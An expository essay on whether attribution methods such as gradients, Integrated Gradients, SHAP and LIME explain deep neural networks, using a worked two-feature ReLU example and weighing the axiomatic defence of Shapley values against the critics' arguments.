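# Do Shapley values and other attribution methods explain deep neural networks?

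## What attribution methods compute

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. Given a model and one input, they return a number for each part of the input, representing how much that part contributed to the output. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30 percent, an attribution method might assign plus 12 points to a missed payment, minus 5 to a steady income, and so on. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which date from 2016 and 2017. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and the study of chemical binding.

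People want attribution methods because modern models are so large. A deep neural network computes its output through so many arithmetic steps that a person learns almost nothing from reading them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the premise that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. Researchers disagree about whether a list of contributions can serve as that explanation. Critics argue that the contributions are local or linear summaries of a function that is neither, and that no number of such summaries would let us understand it. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the numbers represent.

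### Networks, features and baselines

A network is a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns one number, such as a probability of default or a score for the label "lion". Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and its slope changes abruptly where two regions meet.

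A feature is one part of the input that receives a score, such as a column in a table, a pixel, a word, or a patch of neighbouring pixels. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend the baseline on the grounds that people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for an image network. The baseline can also be a whole distribution of inputs, such as the training data, in which case the method averages over it. An attribution is then a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the output at $x$ relative to the baseline.

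One small network is enough to show how the methods differ:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows where simple methods fail, using a network whose output rises with the sum of two features until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 from there on. When the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the output goes from 0 to 1. Either feature alone would be enough to cause this increase, and an attribution has to divide it between the two.

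### Gradients and removal

The oldest of the common methods for deep networks is the gradient,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

which is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves by a tiny amount and the other features stay put. For an image, the gradients of all the pixels make up a picture, the "saliency map", which Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013. Within a linear region of a ReLU network the gradient is simply the list of weights of the linear function that the network computes there.

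At (1, 1) the features sum to 2, which is past the kink, so the function is flat there and the gradient is (0, 0). A common variant multiplies each component of the gradient by the value of its feature, but when the gradient is zero, the product is also zero.

A second method removes one feature at a time, by setting it to its baseline value, and records how far the output drops. The drop is $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$ for the first feature and also zero for the second. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation. Each feature has already contributed all it can, so neither nudging nor removing one feature changes the output.

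These zeros are all correct, because small changes at (1, 1) don't affect the output, and neither does removing either feature alone. But they don't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0, even though the two features make up the whole input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this disqualifying. Their sensitivity axiom requires a feature to receive a nonzero attribution if it is the only difference between input and baseline and the outputs differ. The gradient violates this axiom even with a single feature. For example, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, but its gradient at 2 is zero.

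### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the network's output with respect to feature $i$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral, and 20 to 300 calls to the network reportedly suffice.

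In the example the line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, and the output at each is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Up to $\alpha = 1/2$ the function is still climbing and each partial derivative is 1. After that the function is flat and each partial derivative is 0. Hence

$$\phi_1 = (1 - 0)\left[\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0\, d\alpha\right] = 0.5,$$

and by the same calculation $\phi_2 = 0.5$. The derivative does not exist at the kink itself, but the line crosses the kink at a single point, which adds nothing to the integral. All of the credit comes from the first half of the line, from inputs such as (0.2, 0.2). The neighbourhood of (1, 1), the input under explanation, contributes nothing.

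### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among its members. Applied to a network, it requires a value function $v(S)$, the rule that fixes what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ count as present. The simplest rule keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values and sets the rest to the baseline. Others average over data in place of a fixed baseline, and the choice among them can change the answer. Once $v$ is in place, the attribution to feature $i$ is

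$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the amount by which the output changes when feature $i$ joins a set of features that are already present. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all $n$ features arrive in random order. So the formula amounts to something quite simple: let the features arrive one by one, note how much the output changes when $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order.

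Two features have only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Change when $x_1$ arrives | Change when $x_2$ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 1$ | $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 0$ |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0$ | $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 1$ |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders splits it evenly. Integrated Gradients gives the same result. The Shapley value averages over the two paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the edges of the square, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. The results agree here because the two features play identical roles, but they can differ in other cases. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where the output is 1. The first feature is always the smaller along the straight line, so Integrated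 Gradients assigns it all the credit, (1, 0). The Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5), because changing either feature alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective.

Lundberg and Lee gave the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to Shapley values whose value function is the model's expected output given the features in $S$. The usual software approximates this expectation by filling in the missing features from a background dataset as though they were independent of the features in $S$.

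Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) says exact calculation is generally limited to about 20 features. Beyond that, most programs estimate the values from a sample of orders or subsets. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) exceeded this limit by using techniques for proving properties of networks. It computed exact values for a network on tabular data with $2^{25}$ subsets, or over 33 million. It also computed exact values for one image of a handwritten digit, cut into 64 patches, in 34 seconds. This was possible because the method could prove that the output was constant across huge numbers of subsets, without evaluating each one.

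### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes a different route, by way of statistics. The method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the network as a black box and fits a linear function to its behaviour around one input. It first makes many altered copies of the input, in each of which a random selection of features is absent: words deleted from a text, or patches of an image in plain grey. It then runs the network on every copy, gives each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original, and looks for the linear function $g$ that best matches the results:

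$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present, $x_z$ is the corresponding altered input, $\pi(z)$ is a weight based on how close $x_z$ is to the original input, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated explanations. In the original version, the penalty is a hard cap on the number of nonzero coefficients. The coefficients $w_i$ are the attribution. The result is a local linear approximation, which approaches the tangent given by the gradient as the altered inputs get closer to the original.

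LIME's coefficients depend heavily on how the altered inputs are weighted. The example has only four, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, least squares gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and a constant $w_0$ of 0.25. The coefficients match the Shapley values, but the fit is poor because the linear function reaches 1.25 at (1, 1), where the true output is 1. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) sets out the default weights in the image version of LIME. The original input gets a weight of 1, an input with one of its two features missing gets 0.5, and an input with both missing gets about 0.0003. The only input with an output of 0 then has almost no effect on the fit, and the coefficients come out at about 0.001 each. On this network, LIME therefore behaves like the Shapley value when the neighbourhood is wide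 and like the gradient when it is narrow.

Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the agreement exact. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives infinite weight to the input with every feature present and the input with every feature absent, so the linear function has to match the model's output on both. In the example, this means the constant must be 0 and the two coefficients must sum to 1. The best fit to the other two inputs is then 0.5 for each coefficient. A Shapley value is therefore also a coefficient in a linear regression, although the regression's "neighbourhood" extends all the way to the baseline.

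### Completeness and linearity

Two properties do much of the work in later arguments about these methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues give exact definitions of both. A method has *completeness* if its attributions always add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is an input drawn from the baseline distribution. With a single baseline input the right-hand side is just $f(x) - f(x')$. In the example this difference is 1, which 0.5 and 0.5 add up to and the gradient's two zeros do not.

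A model without interactions has the form $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. An attribution method is *linear* if, in every such model, the attribution to feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$, $x_j$ and the baseline for that feature. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "linearity" for a related property, that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of the attributions for each.) The gradient is linear, since the slope of the sum with respect to $x_j$ is the slope of $f_j$, but it is not complete.

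Linearity and completeness together determine the attributions for any model without interactions. Linearity lets us treat each part as a model with one feature, and completeness then assigns that feature the part's entire change from the baseline. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2^2$ at (2, 3), with baseline (0, 0), every method with both properties must return 6 and 9. But $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ does not split into single-feature parts, so completeness fixes only the total of its attributions. Attributions of (1, 0) or (0.3, 0.7) would have the same total as the even split. A further property, symmetry, selects the even split by requiring equal shares for features with identical roles and values.

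SHAP in its usual form satisfies both properties. Integrated Gradients is linear, and it is complete under conditions slightly stricter than its inventors first stated. Completeness can fail if the straight line runs along a kink. For example, the partial derivatives of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ don't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). LIME with its default weights is not complete, as the coefficients of 0.001 show.

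### Where the methods came from

The mathematics behind these methods is much older than deep neural networks. Lloyd Shapley showed in *A value for n-person games* (1953) that three axioms determine a unique way to assign a value to each player in a cooperative game. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described this value as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition, and used it to divide a harvest between a landlord and the peasants who work the field. The same paper gives a formula for games with a continuum of tiny players. This formula, an integral of partial derivatives along a diagonal, is the direct precursor of Integrated Gradients, and Aumann and Shapley developed the theory behind it in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968). Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to individual predictions before LIME appeared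 in 2016. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods share the same additive form, and that within this form only the Shapley value meets three conditions they considered desirable, including completeness, which they called "local accuracy". Integrated Gradients was published the same year with its own uniqueness theorem. Other researchers later found counterexamples to that theorem, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supplied replacements in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

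A uniqueness theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the method. But the axioms were meant for dividing a payoff fairly. Dividing a network's output is supposed to tell people something about the network, and a fair division won't necessarily do that.

### Three tests of an explanation

An account of a network explains the network to the extent that it is true of the model, predicts new responses, and is short enough to understand.

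Whether an attribution is true depends on what its numbers are taken to mean. In the example, the first feature's 0.5 is true as an average over the two orders in which the features can be added, but false as a measure of what the network would lose without that feature, since that loss is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation can rarely be faithful everywhere unless it completely describes the model, and they settle for "local fidelity", which is agreement with the model near the input.

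An account is predictive if it lets someone work out how the model will respond to new inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues have this in mind when they consider what a user wants from an attribution. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would change the decision, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. A reader with only the attribution (0.5, 0.5) and the output of 1 might reasonably expect an output of 0.5 at (0, 1), but the network returns 1.

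The brevity test rules out giving the network's full list of weights as an explanation. That list would pass the other two tests, since it is true and predicts every response, but nobody can take it in. Attributions can also be too long to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. LIME therefore limits the number of features it reports, which makes its explanations somewhat less accurate.

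## The case that attributions are real, if simplified, explanations

Defenders of attribution methods agree that a short list of numbers leaves out most of what a network does, but they argue that the list can still be an explanation. Their best-known argument is the mathematical claim that, if an explanation is to be a list of contributions, only one such list is acceptable.

### What the axioms secure

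Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that, like LIME's linear function, add up a constant and one number for each feature that is present, and they ask for three properties. Local accuracy is completeness under another name. Missingness gives no credit to a feature that the input lacked in the first place. The third property, consistency, does most of the work. Let $v$ and $v'$ be the value functions of two models. If

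$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \quad \text{for every set } S \text{ without } i,$$

then $\phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$. In other words, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, then the feature's attribution must not fall.

This requirement seems uncontroversial, but the Saabas method, an earlier method for tree models, violates it, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out. The Saabas method follows an input down a decision tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at the split that uses it. Suppose two independent features are each "yes" half the time, and a tree returns 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. If the tree splits on $x_1$ first, then for an input where both are "yes" the average output goes from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1,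 so $x_1$ gets 0.25 and $x_2$ gets 0.5. Now add 0.1 to the output whenever $x_2$ is "yes", and let the new tree split on $x_2$ first. The averages become 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1, so $x_2$ gets only 0.3, even though it matters more than before. Its Shapley value rises from 0.375 to 0.425. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that attributions can be meaningfully compared only if the method is consistent.

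Lundberg and Lee rely on a theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 to show that only Shapley values qualify. Consistency, applied in both directions, implies that a feature's attribution can depend only on what the feature adds to each set of other features. Any value function is also a sum of "team bonuses", amounts that count only when all the features of some team are present. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), the bonuses are 1 for the first feature alone, 1 for the second alone, and −1 for the pair. Deleting a team's bonus doesn't change what features outside the team add, so their attributions must be the same in the simpler model that remains. Features that are on every team are interchangeable, so they must equally share whatever is left of the total that local accuracy requires. Applying this argument to models with no bonuses, then one, then two, and so on, shows that each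 bonus must be split evenly among the features on its team. In the example, each feature gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is its Shapley value.

The step that gives interchangeable features equal credit needs the symmetry axiom. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they believed that consistency implied it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, shows that it does not. The counterexample adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in the output. This meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, yet for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ it gives all the credit to whichever feature comes first. (The Saabas method also uses a single order, but it isn't consistent because the order changes with the tree.) Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that adds symmetry and limits the conditions to features present in the input.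 The correction does little to weaken the case for Shapley values, since equal credit for equal contributions is a natural requirement.

Lundberg and Lee also checked the result against people's intuitions. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise, and asked them to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley values are 1 and 1. Another 52 people divided a profit of 5 dollars among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where the profit depended only on the best result. Here the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. People's answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with the output of rival methods.

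But a doctor might want to know how the score would change if a symptom went away. The cough has a credit of plus 1, yet a patient who lost the cough and kept the fever would go from a score of 2 to a score of 5. Dividing up a score is a different task from predicting what will change it, and the participants did only the first. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue more generally that Shapley values are not a natural solution to the goals people have when they ask for explanations. According to *Feature Importance* (2023), it isn't clear why importance should add up at all when features interact, or what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The value is the average change in output when the feature is added, over all orders of adding the features, though it is harder to think of a decision for which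 a loan applicant would need that average.

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) raises a similar objection to a published example in which four features contribute 2.5, 0.5, 3 and −2 to a mortality rate of 4. Someone who sees only these numbers has a black-box explanation as well as a black-box prediction, with no reason to think that adding the four makes medical sense. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further and presents functions for which exact Shapley values give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. The theorem shows which division of credit obeys the axioms, but not whether that is the division we want.

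### From single predictions to the whole model

Critics object that attributions are merely local, since each one describes a single prediction. Defenders answer that researchers can compute attributions for every input in a dataset and study them together. Lundberg and colleagues developed this approach for tree ensembles, models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, but they used the structure of trees to write an algorithm, TreeExplainer, that runs in polynomial time. They applied it to three medical problems: the risk of death among 14,407 Americans over about 20 years, the progression of kidney disease in 3,939 patients, and the length of 147,000 hospital procedures.

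The simplest summary is the average size of a feature's attributions,

$$\bar{\phi}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl|\phi_i(x)\bigr|.$$

Practitioners typically discard features for which this number is small, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) observes. Ranking features is common in medical research too. *Multi-horizon machine learning for population-level hypertension risk stratification in the UK Biobank*, for example, reports the top 15 features of its best model for each prediction task. But an average can hide differences between people. Lundberg and colleagues prefer a "summary plot", which has a row for each feature and a dot for each person, placed according to the feature's attribution for that person. In the mortality data, many medical test results have a small average effect and a long tail of people for whom the effect is large. The tails nearly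 all point towards higher risk, so there seem to be many ways for an abnormal test result to signal an early death and few for one to signal an unusually long life.

A "dependence plot" shows more of the model. It puts the value of one feature on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis, again with a dot for each person. For a model without interactions, any linear and complete method returns the feature's own part of the model, $f_j$, minus its average:

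$$\phi_j(x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,[f_j(X_j)],$$

so the dots trace out the curve $f_j$ itself, shifted up or down by a constant. The $n$ plots together then amount to a complete description of the model wherever there are data, however curved its parts are. This is a good reply to anyone who says that local summaries can never add up to the whole function. In this class of models, they do.

When features do interact, the dots spread out vertically. With $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and baseline (0, 0), the attribution to $x_1 = 1$ is 1 if $x_2 = 0$ and 0.5 if $x_2 = 1$, so the plot has two dots at $x_1 = 1$. Lundberg and colleagues found this kind of spread for blood pressure in the mortality model, where a systolic pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. They also split the attributions into individual effects and pairwise interactions, and found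 that the gap in predicted risk between men and women is widest at age 60.

Their most practical result came from attributing the model's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, instead of the prediction itself, and tracking each feature's share over time. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the hospital data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the plot for one of the rooms clearly showed when it began. The same method also revealed two real problems that nobody had noticed: a temporary fault in the electronic records, and a feature for an irregular heartbeat that slowly became misleading as staff and technology changed.

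There are several reasons to doubt that these impressive results from trees carry over to deep networks. One is that the values are harder to compute. Without an equivalent of TreeExplainer, researchers have to estimate them, and Lundberg and colleagues calculate that low-variance estimates by general-purpose methods would have taken almost two days of processor time for the kidney data, and over three years with interactions included. Deep SHAP, a faster method that Lundberg and Lee designed for networks, replaces each nonlinear component with a linear one, so its output is only an approximation. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) describes networks that calculate Shapley values as they run, built from modules that each take only two to four inputs. The values are exact for shallow networks, but for deep ones the paper proves only local accuracy and missingness.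 Without consistency, the uniqueness argument no longer applies.

The other reason is that a dependence plot needs a feature that means the same thing in every input. Blood pressure does, but the pixel at a given position might show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. Lundberg and colleagues recommend trees for tables "where features are individually meaningful", and consider deep learning more appropriate for images, speech and language. Global summaries should therefore transfer reasonably well to a network trained on medical records, with some estimation error, but a network trained on photographs has no obvious feature to plot on the horizontal axis.

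Even when the plots work, readers can understand them only as well as they understand the numbers plotted. *ExSum* (2022) argues that people must understand local explanations before they can use them to understand a model.

### Explanations as idealisations

A critic can also object that these explanations are simply false. LIME's linear function is not what the network computes, and the two sometimes disagree. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the "rationalization objection" and reconstructs it in three premises:

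1. The explanation computes a different function from the original model.
2. It matches the original model's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two premises. The second is unavoidable, because a simple model that matched the network perfectly could replace it. Fleisher rejects the third because some of the best explanations in science have both faults. The ideal gas law treats a gas as though its molecules never interacted. A well-known account of why vampire bats feed unsuccessful hunters assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. The philosopher Catherine Elgin has called them "felicitous falsehoods", and *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020)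 applies that idea to opaque models.

A falsehood isn't helpful just because it is simple. Fleisher says a good idealisation does three things. It makes the model simple enough to grasp, it flags what doesn't matter by setting its influence to zero in a way that competent users will recognise, and it suppresses some real influences so that others stand out, as the bat model does with the accidents of sexual reproduction. Fleisher thinks LIME does all three. Its linear function is easy to read, it greys out the unimportant parts of an image, and it ignores large changes to an input to focus on small ones. A rejected loan applicant would probably rather hear about a modest increase in income than about an enormous change in past borrowing. Fleisher treats these features as evidence that an idealisation is successful, though further facts can defeat that evidence, and also requires the explanation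 to predict the network's behaviour well. Fleisher holds that someone understands a decision if they accept information about the causal patterns behind it and can use that information, but leaves open that there are other ways to understand.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that idealisations can explain, but judges current methods less favourably. Sullivan adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's standard that an explanatory idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. The gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature, where the interactions between molecules that it ignores make almost no difference to how a gas behaves. A more exact equation shows this, because its extra terms shrink towards zero under those conditions. A 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution did not meet the standard. To save computation, the modellers let nitrogen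 from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The distance that road pollution travels makes a large difference to who is responsible for it, so the model attributed too large a share of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

Sullivan suggests ways to turn this standard into tests. One test is agreement, which requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model. In a comparison Sullivan cites, the best method came close to 85 percent, and LIME was often lower. Another is elimination, which requires the model's decision to stay the same when any or all of the features that are irrelevant according to the explanation are removed. For example, the network $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ has a gradient of (0, 0) at (1, 1), so both features are irrelevant according to the gradient. Removing both changes the output from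 1 to 0, so the gradient fails this test. The Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 pass, but only because neither feature is irrelevant according to them. They do badly on agreement because they suggest the wrong output when one feature is missing.

Sullivan doesn't know of any experiment that tests elimination directly. But other researchers have built models for which LIME and SHAP fail to show the most important feature, and Sullivan takes this as a sign that the methods don't reliably meet the standard. Another problem is that people who receive an attribution often know little about machine learning. The gas law works partly because physicists know where it is false and switch to a different equation at high pressure, but people reading an attribution often have no alternative to switch to.

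Fleisher and Sullivan seem to disagree here. Fleisher allows an explanation to hide things that affect the output, provided that the user isn't interested in them, while Strevens's standard forbids it. Fleisher's position is more plausible as a general view of science, because the bat model would fail the stricter test. But it makes the quality of an attribution depend on the question. The values 0.5 and 0.5 leave out the fact that either feature would have been enough alone. That omission is harmless to someone who wants to know which features raised the output from 0 to 1, but seriously misleading to someone who is thinking of removing one of them. To count as an idealisation, an attribution should therefore come with a statement of what it ignores and where it stops working. LIME partly does this, since it can show when no linear function fits well. Completeness gives no such warning,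 because it guarantees only that the numbers add up correctly with every feature present, and they may still be badly wrong when only some are.

Fleisher admits that different methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that successful uses may currently be rare. Fleisher concludes only that nothing in principle prevents an unfaithful explanation from giving real understanding. This is enough to refute the claim that attributions must be mere rationalisations, but it gives little reason to trust any particular attribution.

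Scientists often explain a model hoping to learn about the disease or climate it was trained on. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) supports this practice with the idea of "mediated understanding", in which an attribution suggests a hypothesis about the world and researchers then test it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, agree that attributions can suggest hypotheses, but argue that they can't do more than that without outside evidence. Even if a model predicts perfectly and an explanation describes it perfectly, the model might reach its correct answers by a route that has nothing to do with how the phenomenon works. Predictive success depends only on outcomes, and faithfulness only on how well the explanation matches the model, so improving either won't reveal the phenomenon's mechanism. Oh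 and Jin hold that even a candidate hypothesis needs some support from prior theory, comparable systems or a possible experiment. Their argument doesn't address whether attributions explain the model itself.

### Any model, at no cost in accuracy

The last, practical argument is that LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs on chosen inputs, so they work on any model without changing it. Lundberg and Lee point out that the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex even for experts to interpret, so without explanation methods, people who want to understand their model may have to settle for a less accurate one.

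The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has replied that the dilemma is often imaginary. For many uses, a small decision tree or a linear model is about as accurate as a deep network, so it makes more sense to use the simple model than to explain the complicated one. Her advice seems reasonable when the accuracies are equal, but Lundberg and colleagues have evidence that simple models are not always more interpretable. They simulated medical outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index, and made the dependence on body mass index increasingly curved. As they did so, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant features, because it used them to approximate a curve that it couldn't represent. A tree model gave less weight to such features, even at a level of curvature where the two models were equally accurate. Someone who read the linear model's coefficients would therefore understand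 the model but be wrong about which features affected the outcome.

Rudin's alternative is least attractive for tasks such as image recognition and translation, where, as Fleisher notes, many developers see a significant accuracy advantage for deep networks. The practical argument for attributions is strongest for these tasks, but attributions are also hardest to compute and to combine into a global picture there. A method that works on any model can't use the structure of a particular one, so it must query the model many times, and its estimates vary from run to run. The fact that a method can be applied to every model is also no reason to think its answers are informative, since a method that listed the features in alphabetical order would also work on any network without reducing its accuracy.

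## The case that many local linear approximations do not add up to an interpretation

Critics doubt that pooling attributions from many inputs, as Lundberg and colleagues do, leads to an understanding of the whole model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An attribution lists the coefficients of a linear function that fits the network on some set of inputs.
2. Even a complete collection of such functions, each of them perfectly accurate, need not give anyone an understanding of the network.
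3. A linear function that matches the network exactly at one input can fail at the inputs next to it, so the functions we have computed are a poor guide to those we haven't.
4. Therefore, attributions for many inputs do not add up to an interpretation of the network.

### Eight methods as linear fits

LIME is openly a linear fit, and Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values come from one too. It is less obvious that gradient methods belong to the same family, since they involve no regression. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that they do. Each of the eight popular methods they studied picks the linear function $g$ that minimises

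$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input $x$, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, which defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches the network $f$ on the disturbed input. The eight methods differ only in their neighbourhood and their loss.

Two losses cover all eight. One is the squared difference between the outputs of $f$ and $g$, as in LIME. The other is the squared difference between their slopes, which Han and colleagues call gradient matching. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so it has only one list of weights $w$ with which to match slopes that vary from point to point. The best it can do is to match their average:

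$$w = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\nabla f(x + \xi)\bigr].$$

If the disturbances are Gaussian noise, this average is SmoothGrad, a method for making saliency maps less noisy. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average becomes the ordinary gradient. If the disturbed inputs are instead the points on a straight line from zero to the input, the average slope times the input gives Integrated Gradients.

The table lists all eight methods. Its last column shows their results for the network $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where every method gives the two features equal attributions.

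| Method | Inputs on which the linear function has to fit | What it has to match | Attribution to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise around the input, shrinking to zero | Slopes | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | Slopes | 0.08 |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise around the input | Outputs | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | Points on the line from zero, very close to the input | Slopes | 0 |
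| Integrated Gradients | All points on the line from zero to the input | Slopes | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature removed | Outputs | 0 |
| LIME | The input with random features removed, with most weight on small removals | Outputs | 0.001 |
| Kernel SHAP | The input with random features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 0.5 |

The figures for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise instead of removing features, assume noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Since the network is flat wherever the features sum to more than 1, SmoothGrad's result is the probability that the noise pushes the sum from 2 to below 1. With a standard deviation of 1 this probability is 0.24, and it approaches 0.5 as the noise grows. Changing the noise level alone can therefore move SmoothGrad from the gradient's result to SHAP's. Methods often disagree about the same prediction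 partly because they describe the network's behaviour on different sets of inputs.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of functions that a method may use as explanations, and measure the distance from the network to this set by the worst error of its best member:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x).$$

However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the worst error over all inputs of the best member of $\mathcal{G}$. The explanation is itself a member of $\mathcal{G}$, so its error must be at least this large at some input, and any neighbourhood around that input proves the claim.

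The linear function that approximates $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ on the unit square with the smallest maximum error is $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which is off by 0.25 at all four corners. So every linear explanation of this network is wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere on the square. The tangent at (1, 1) is the constant 1, which is exact near (1, 1) but wrong by 1 at (0, 0).

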